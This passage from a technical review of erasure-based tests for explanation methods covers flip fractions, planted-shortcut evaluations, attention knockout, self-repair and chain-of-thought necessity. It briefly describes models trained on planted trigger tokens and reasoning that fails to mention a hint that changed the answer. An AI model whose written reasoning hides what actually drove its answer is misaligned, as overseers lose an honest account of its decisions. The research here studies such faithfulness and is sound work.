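Nguyen also tested whether explanations that flip decisions quickly are more useful to people. Crowd workers saw a text with its 10 or 20 top-ranked words highlighted and had to guess the neural network's output, even if that output was wrong. Five workers judged each explanation, for a total of 8,100 judgements on film reviews and 7,200 on newsgroup posts. The sample deliberately included many of the network's mistakes, because workers can often guess a correct output just by reading the text.

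| Ranking | Film reviews, flip fraction | Film reviews, correct guesses | Newsgroups, flip fraction | Newsgroups, correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 | 52% | 0.89 | 62% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.20 | 80% | 0.53 | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.07 | 85% | 0.26 | 76% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.06 | 87% | 0.27 | 74% |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 85% | 0.22 | 79% |

Across methods, flip fractions agree well with shares of correct guesses. On the newsgroup posts, both measures give the same ranking, and on film reviews, the three methods with nearly equal flip fractions also have similar shares of correct guesses.

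For individual explanations, the agreement is much weaker. Nguyen calculated the correlation between flip fraction and the share of workers who guessed correctly, separately for each combination of predicted and true class. The correlation should be negative, because a lower flip fraction is better. On film reviews, it ranged from −0.08 to −0.28. On the newsgroup posts, it was between −0.08 and −0.20 in three of the four groups, and +0.13 in the fourth. With only five workers per explanation, some of this weakness is bound to come from noise.

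The network's confidence also obscures part of the relationship, because its confident decisions flip later but are easier for workers to guess. A regression on the film reviews separated these effects. Among equally confident predictions of the same type, workers guessed correctly 3.7 percentage points more often when the flip fraction was 0.1 lower. The regression explained only 18% of the variation.

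One newsgroup post shows how an explanation can do well on the flip test and still mislead people. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary", and deleting a few such words flipped the decision. All of them are more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and the network predicted that the post came from there. But the post was plainly from the atheism newsgroup, and the workers guessed that the network had predicted atheism. The explanation showed words the network relied on, but the workers couldn't have known that "thank" counted as evidence of Christianity.

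So a low correlation with human guesses shows that a faithful list of words may not be enough for someone to predict the model, not that flip counts are bad measures of faithfulness. People also use explanations for different purposes. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, designed separate tasks for spotting the worse of two models, guessing the predicted class from the highlighted words alone, and finding the correct label when the model is unsure. They used only confident predictions for the second task and only uncertain ones for the third, which avoids averaging the two cases together.

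### Tests with a planted cause

A more direct check is to build a model whose reasons are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) by adding invented tokens to some training texts and letting those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token makes the label "negative" and another makes it "positive", regardless of the rest of the review. In the harder versions, a token affects the label only when a second one is also present, or the order of two tokens determines the label.

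They then checked that the model had learned the rule. On new texts containing the planted tokens, models trained with those tokens chose the correct label at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original texts did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. A faithful ranking should therefore put the planted tokens at the top. The score is precision, the share of the top places that planted tokens occupy. Only the first place counts for a one-token rule, and the first two count for a two-token rule.

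No method did well in every test. Ranking words by the length of their gradient vector gave a precision of at least 0.96 in eight of nine tests on BERT, and 0.87 in the ninth. On LSTMs, its precision was only 0.50 to 0.56 in all six tests with two-token rules. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked perfectly for the one-token rule on LSTMs, but its precision on BERT was never above 0.59. The choice of replacement token also mattered. In one test on BERT, LIME's precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token.

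Zhou and Shah ran both kinds of test, while Bastings and colleagues didn't count flips. For their planted tests, Zhou and Shah assigned labels at random, so that the original text couldn't help predict them, and then added or changed words to match the labels. The table compares the flip fractions for an ordinary RoBERTa model with the precision on models that had learned a planted cause.

| Ranking | Flip fraction (lower is better) | Precision, word added to both classes | Precision, sentence added to both classes | Precision, sentence added to one class | Precision, words replaced in both classes |
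|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Every method beats random order on both kinds of test, and LIME does well on both. Otherwise, the flip fraction is a poor guide to precision. The gradient has the worst flip fraction of the real methods, but it finds added sentences better than SHAP does. One likely reason is that the length of a gradient is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish words that support the decision from words that oppose it. In an ordinary review, the gradient can rank opposing words highly, which delays the flip. This matters less in a text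 with an added sentence, where little else affects the decision.

When a sentence is planted only in positive texts, deleting it leaves a text that resembles a negative one, so the decision should flip. The beam search finds the planted sentence with a precision of 0.92 in this test, the best of any method. When each class has its own planted sentences, deleting one leaves no evidence for either class, so the decision may not flip, and the search's precision falls to 0.67. An erasure test can therefore underrate a word that fully determined the decision if removing it doesn't make the other class more likely.

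When a rule requires two tokens, deleting either one breaks the rule and may flip the decision at once. A ranking that puts one token first and the other near the bottom could then get a perfect flip count, even though it misses half of the cause.

Planted tests also have limits. The planted causes are simpler than most of what a model learns from real text, and success with one rule doesn't carry over to another. Precision can also be too strict. If the added sentence is "A total waste of time", the model may need only the word "waste", but a ranking loses points for leaving out the other words.

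### What to report with a flip count

A flip fraction is easier to interpret alongside the result for a random order and the best result a search can find. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, LIME covers 94% of the distance between random order and the beam search, leave-one-out 67%, and the gradient 38%. This scaling resembles the normalisation by Edin and colleagues and makes comparisons between models fairer. However, the beam search optimised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a search that optimised flips directly might raise the upper reference point.

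Studies that compare models should also match the texts by confidence, for example by comparing only decisions that both models made with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. A probability of 0.85 may not mean the same thing in two models. Researchers can check this by testing whether removing items in random order flips the matched decisions at about the same point in both. Controlling for confidence in a regression, as Nguyen did, uses all the texts but assumes that the effect of confidence is linear.

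The result should also hold when the erased words are replaced in several different ways. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Running the test on a copy of the model with random weights adds little work, and its results should include the change in probability as well as the flip rate, so that readers can recognise near-ties.

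## Does the test carry over to transformers and generated text?

The test carries over, but the experimenter has to change both what to erase and what to count as an effect. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that they had only tested models with a single final attention layer, and they warned that a decision flip is too coarse a signal when a model has a huge number of possible outputs. A classifier with ten topics rarely changes its decision by accident, but a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so almost any change to the prompt can alter the wording somewhere.

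### Why zeroing one weight removes so little

A transformer processes a text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, a small network that works on each token's vector separately. The layer adds both outputs to the vector it received:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

A transformer's attention sublayer contains several heads, each with its own attention weights. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one token has 144 separate weights on another. The final attention layer that Serrano and Smith tested had one weight per item.

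Setting one of the 144 weights to zero does not stop the other eleven heads in that layer, or any head in the other layers, from attending to the same token. Neighbouring tokens that already contain its information can also pass it on. The receiving token keeps whatever information it gained in earlier layers, because its old vector is added directly to the attention output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much this direct path matters by comparing the size of a token vector's contribution from other tokens with the size of what it keeps from itself. Earlier work had assumed equal shares, but in BERT and similar models the share from other tokens was considerably below half.

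The tokens can still mix heavily across layers. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object that the vector on the direct path already contains context from the layers below. For example, if each of 12 layers replaced 20% of a vector with information from other tokens, only 0.8¹², or about 7%, of the original would remain.

### Blocking attention over a range of layers

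Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a language model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The model predicts the next word at the last token, "by", so information about "Beats Music" has to get there. They look for the layers where this happens with a method they call attention knockout:

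1. Run the model on the whole sentence and record the probability of its answer.
2. Choose the tokens to block, such as the subject "Beats Music".
3. Set the last token's attention scores for these tokens to minus infinity, in every head of several neighbouring layers.
4. Run the model again and compute the relative change in the answer's probability.
5. Move the window of layers up by one and repeat.

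Within each head, knockout is equivalent to Serrano and Smith's zeroing and renormalising, but it covers all heads at once across several consecutive layers.

For each of two models, Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly. The window covered 9 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words, such as "is owned", lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the last token first receives information about the relation, and only then receives the answer from the subject.

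The method blocks one route but leaves the subject in the input, so "owned" can still attend to "Beats Music" and pass the information to "by". Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that information may have crossed between the blocked positions in earlier layers, so they block a range of layers instead of one. A large fall is therefore good evidence that the model used the route, but a small fall is poor evidence that it didn't depend on the subject.

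They also erased whole sublayers. At the last token of the subject, they set the output of ten consecutive MLP sublayers to zero, then measured what share of the 50 words most strongly associated with the resulting vector were related to the subject. Removing early MLP sublayers lowered this share by about 88%, while removing attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which also blocks the output of whole modules, finds a different pattern in newer models. In Qwen-based models, the early attention sublayers contributed more than the MLP sublayers to recalling a fact at this position. The two studies measure different effects, but the pattern in GPT-2 evidently can't be assumed to hold in other models.

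### Zeroing a token's value vector

In each head, the tokens' queries and keys determine the attention weights, and their values enter the weighted sum. Mohebbi and colleagues erase only the value. For one layer at a time, they set token j's value vector to zero in all heads and recompute the layer's output for token i. They use the cosine distance between the new and original outputs to score how much token i depends on token j in that layer.

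They leave the queries and keys alone because changing the token's input vector would also change the attention weights, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of removing that token's content. Since they compare the complete layer's outputs, the score also includes the effects of the MLP sublayer and the direct path, which attention weights don't measure.

Value zeroing and knockout both remove the blocked token's contribution, but only knockout renormalises the other tokens' weights. Geva and colleagues describe the two as having the same blocking effect, which is true only for the blocked token. The attention output will often be smaller with value zeroing, so the receiving token's old vector makes up more of the sum when the two are added.

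Mohebbi and colleagues tested their scores on sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the model must choose between "do" and "does", and the right choice depends only on "pictures". Value zeroing highlighted these deciding words better than the other layer-by-layer methods, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

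High scores for the right words show that the method is plausible. To check its faithfulness, they combined the scores across layers and compared them with the fall in the correct word's probability when they blanked out each input word. The rank correlation was 0.26 for BERT before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. No other method they compared did better (raw attention scored −0.10 and −0.07), but the correlation is low for two methods that both work by erasure. Most words in these sentences probably have little effect, so their ranking may be largely noise. Even so, combining erasure scores from single layers is a poor substitute for erasing the word itself.

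### Later layers that compensate

Removing one part of a transformer can also change how later layers behave. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model, by replacing its output with output from other prompts, causes another layer to make up for some of the loss. The effect occurs even in models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text from the training distribution. They found that later layers compensated for the ablation in all of these models, though usually incompletely and by an amount that varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the later layers added back more than the ablation had removed.

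Rushing and Nanda trace part of the compensation to the final normalisation step, which rescales the last vector to a standard size. If ablating a head makes the vector 10% smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything left in it by about 11%. This is much like renormalising attention weights, except that the step is built into the model. They trace another part to small sets of neurons that counteract the ablation.

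Compensation changes what a leave-one-out score measures:

leave-one-out score = the part's own contribution − what later parts add back

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the score of the model's answer and head B adds 1.0. If later layers add back 1.4 when A is removed and nothing when B is removed, A's leave-one-out score is 0.6 and B's is 1.0, which reverses their ranking. If the later layers add back 2.3 for A, its leave-one-out score is −0.3, so A appears to lower the answer's score even though it directly adds 2.0.

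The backup appears only because of the erasure, whereas in a review that calls a film both dull and wooden, both words are present from the start. The lower score correctly describes what the model does without head A, but not what head A did in the original run. Because compensation varies between prompts, no fixed correction can recover head A's original contribution from the lower score. Both studies ablated heads or layers, so they don't establish how much compensation distorts scores for words in a prompt.

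### What replaces the flip

Deleting text from the prompt avoids the problem of information reaching the output by many routes, because no head in any layer can attend to text that isn't there. The experimenter still has to decide how to compare the answers generated with and without that text.

The usual choice is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer, as in the leave-one-out scores for language models. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, average the log-probabilities over the answer's n tokens, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they are long:

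score = exp[(1/n) × Σ log p(token t | remaining input, earlier answer tokens)]

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues use this score to test rankings of image patches and words in models that answer questions about pictures. They remove the top-ranked items step by step and measure the area under the curve, where lower is better. On one benchmark, their own ranking method, VTRACE, reached 0.180 when they removed both patches and words, against 0.204 for the best of seven rivals. When they removed only patches, VTRACE reached 0.352, against 0.384 for the best rival. VTRACE puts patches and words on one scale by measuring how far the answer's likelihood falls when all the patches or all the words are masked, which is close to running the test in advance. This calibration multiplies every patch's score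 by the same number, so it can't change the order of the patches, which makes the image-only result the cleaner evidence.

When a question has a short final answer, the experimenter can erase part of the input, let the model answer again, and check whether the final answer changes. This gives the test a clear decision flip again, because a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers and the wording of the explanation no longer matters. However, models often generate text with some randomness, so the answer may change without any erasure. The experimenter can estimate how often this happens by rerunning the intact prompt several times.

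When a model outputs a number instead of a decision, the test can measure how the number changes. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, had models rate teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts from 1 to 7. They removed ten sentences from each transcript, one after another, and recorded how the rating changed. For fine-tuned models such as BERT, they chose the sentences with SHAP. They asked large language models to name the ten most influential sentences themselves.

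Removing SHAP's sentences typically changed the ratings more. Comparing two different models this way isn't quite fair, since one may be easier to move than the other, but Bueno and colleagues also swapped the selections. SHAP's sentences affected the language models' ratings too, while the sentences that the language models had named had limited and inconsistent effects. (The fine-tuned models encode each sentence separately and merge the results with one attention layer, so for them, deleting a sentence should be equivalent to Serrano and Smith's original operation.)

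### Facts that survive their removal

A new answer may also express the old content in different words, so Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use a separate model to judge whether the new text entails a chosen sentence of the original answer. They give language models a list of facts about a person, one per sentence, and ask for a biography based only on those facts. An explanation selects the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The test generates new biographies from the selected facts alone and from the remaining facts alone.

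They call the results sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but both measure how much of the sentence survives, so a low comprehensiveness is good here, the reverse of the usual definition. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B under two measures, entailment and likelihood. Entailment is the judge's score. The prompt raises the log-probability of the original sentence, and likelihood is the share of that gain that remains.

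| How the facts were selected | Entailment, only these kept | Entailment, these removed | Likelihood, only these kept | Likelihood, these removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words in the sentence | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' method | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Even without the right facts, the new biographies scored above 0.5 on entailment. Rezaee and colleagues explain this by saying that models can write plausible text from what they memorised in training. If so, erasure can fail to detect a fact that the model copied from the prompt, because the model can still produce that fact from its parameters after it is deleted from the prompt.

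Rezaee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their figures give some reason to doubt it. When they removed the facts that share words with the sentence, only 20% of the gain in likelihood remained, but entailment was still 0.54. Some gap is expected because likelihood depends on the exact wording. The gap may also come from the judge, which is an entailment model. Such a model normally chooses between "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral", and a biography that leaves out the fact should be neutral. They drop the neutral option, so the score must fall somewhere between the other two even when the biography doesn't mention the fact. The score was also only 0.60 when the model had only the matching facts. Repeating the test with invented people, whom no model could have memorised, would help to separate the effect of memory from that of a weak judge.

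### Erasing the same amount for every method

Rezaee and colleagues rank the methods by the entailment score when only the selected facts are kept minus the score when they are removed. This gap favours methods that select more facts. If a method selected every fact, the gap would compare the whole prompt with an empty one, and should be very large even though the method had explained nothing. The random selections contain few facts, which may partly explain their negative gap.

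Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found the same kind of bias in a popular pair of soft erasure tests. A soft test has no cut-off and instead uses each token's importance score, which is between 0 and 1, as a probability. To test sufficiency, the experimenter keeps each token's vector with that probability and sets it to zero otherwise. To test comprehensiveness, the experimenter sets it to zero with that probability and keeps it otherwise. Both tests measure the distance between the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary before and after erasure, so the model's decision doesn't have to change.

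A method that gives high scores across the board keeps more tokens in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, and it can do better on both for that reason alone. Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) × Σ s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and s_i is the score of token i. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives the squares of these numbers, 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order, but the sufficiency test keeps 3 tokens on average for the first and 2.3 for the second. With a target of 0.5, both sets of scores become about 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27, so the two methods get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0 to 1 and report the area under the curve.

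They compared attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models, in both classification and open-ended generation. When they equalised the amount of erasure, their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction equalises the expected number of tokens but not the information in them, so keeping "the" counts as much as keeping "Apple". This may be unavoidable, since a measure of each token's information would be close to the importance score under test.

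Huang and Chan also run each test in two ways. In the normal version, the model recomputes its attention weights after the erasure and may draw on other tokens instead. In the other, they fix the weights at their values from the original run, so the change in output comes mainly from the missing content. This removes one way for later layers to compensate, though the MLP sublayers and the final normalisation can still respond. Fixed weights suit questions about what the model did with the intact prompt, while recomputed weights suit questions about what it would do without the erased tokens.

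### Reasoning between the prompt and the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so information from the prompt can also reach the answer through that reasoning. Suppose a prompt says that a box holds 12 eggs and asks how many are in three boxes. The model writes "12 × 3 = 36" and answers 36. If the experimenter deletes "12" from the prompt but keeps the written reasoning, the model will almost certainly still answer 36, because it can copy the number from the reasoning. If the model has to reason again from the shortened prompt, it can only get 36 by guessing.

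Keeping the reasoning fixed measures only the prompt's direct effect on the final answer, while generating the reasoning again measures the total effect. Yuan and colleagues' main test keeps the reasoning fixed but scores it along with the answer, so deleting "12" from the prompt would still lower the total score, because the words "12 × 3" in the reasoning would score lower.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that most methods for attributing an answer to its prompt count only direct effects. They propose also tracing the prompt's indirect effects through earlier generated text. For every generated token or sentence, they score the influence of everything before it, by erasure or another method, and scale the scores to sum to 1. Then they multiply the scores along each path back to the prompt and add up the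 products.

In a made-up example, an answer depends 10% on prompt sentence A, 30% on sentence B and 60% on a reasoning step. The reasoning step itself depends 90% on A and 10% on B. If we count only direct effects, B matters three times as much as A. If we include the indirect effects through the reasoning step, A's total effect is 10% + 60% × 90% = 64% and B's is 30% + 60% × 10% = 36%.

On Llama and Qwen models, this improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. But Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero because negative values make the calculation unstable, so the resulting scores, like attention weights, can't show that a sentence counted against the answer.

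Erasure can also test the reasoning itself. If a model would give the same answer without its written reasoning, the reasoning may be decoration. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure this by blocking the answer's attention to the reasoning, so that it can draw only on the prompt. They compare the model's answer probabilities with and without the block, using KL divergence (a relative of JS divergence that isn't symmetric):

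necessity = KL(answer given prompt and reasoning ‖ answer given prompt alone)

A larger necessity value should mean that the model relied more on its reasoning. To check this, they added a hint to each of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so Qwen3-8B should have had the higher necessity. Instead, its necessity was lower, and the difference was statistically significant.

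A gradient measure, which computes what share of the answer's sensitivity to the tokens falls on the reasoning, put the models in the expected order. Jia and colleagues conclude that the masking measure is biased and unreliable on its own. They also found that a related masking measure, which blocks the answer's attention to the prompt instead, rose and fell with the model's certainty in a model trained to repair code. They therefore prefer the gradient measures.

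The reversal may have a simpler cause. In every case they kept, the hint had changed the answer. A model that writes "the hint says B, so I will answer B" can still get B from the hint in the prompt without access to its reasoning. A correct measure of necessity should therefore be low, even though the reasoning is honest. The judges assessed a different property, whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. The comparison also involves only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ordering them correctly. The result is good evidence that necessity can't stand in for honesty about hints, but weak evidence that gradients can do so.

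Even when the answer's attention to the prompt is blocked, information from the prompt can still reach the answer through the reasoning tokens. The model computed the internal vectors of these tokens while it could still read the prompt, so the vectors may contain the hint even if the words never mention it. An experimenter can prevent this by giving a model the reasoning as plain text, without the prompt. Jia and colleagues' entropy measure is similar. It uses a separate model to measure how uncertain the answer remains given the reasoning. The measure also ranked the two models in the expected order.
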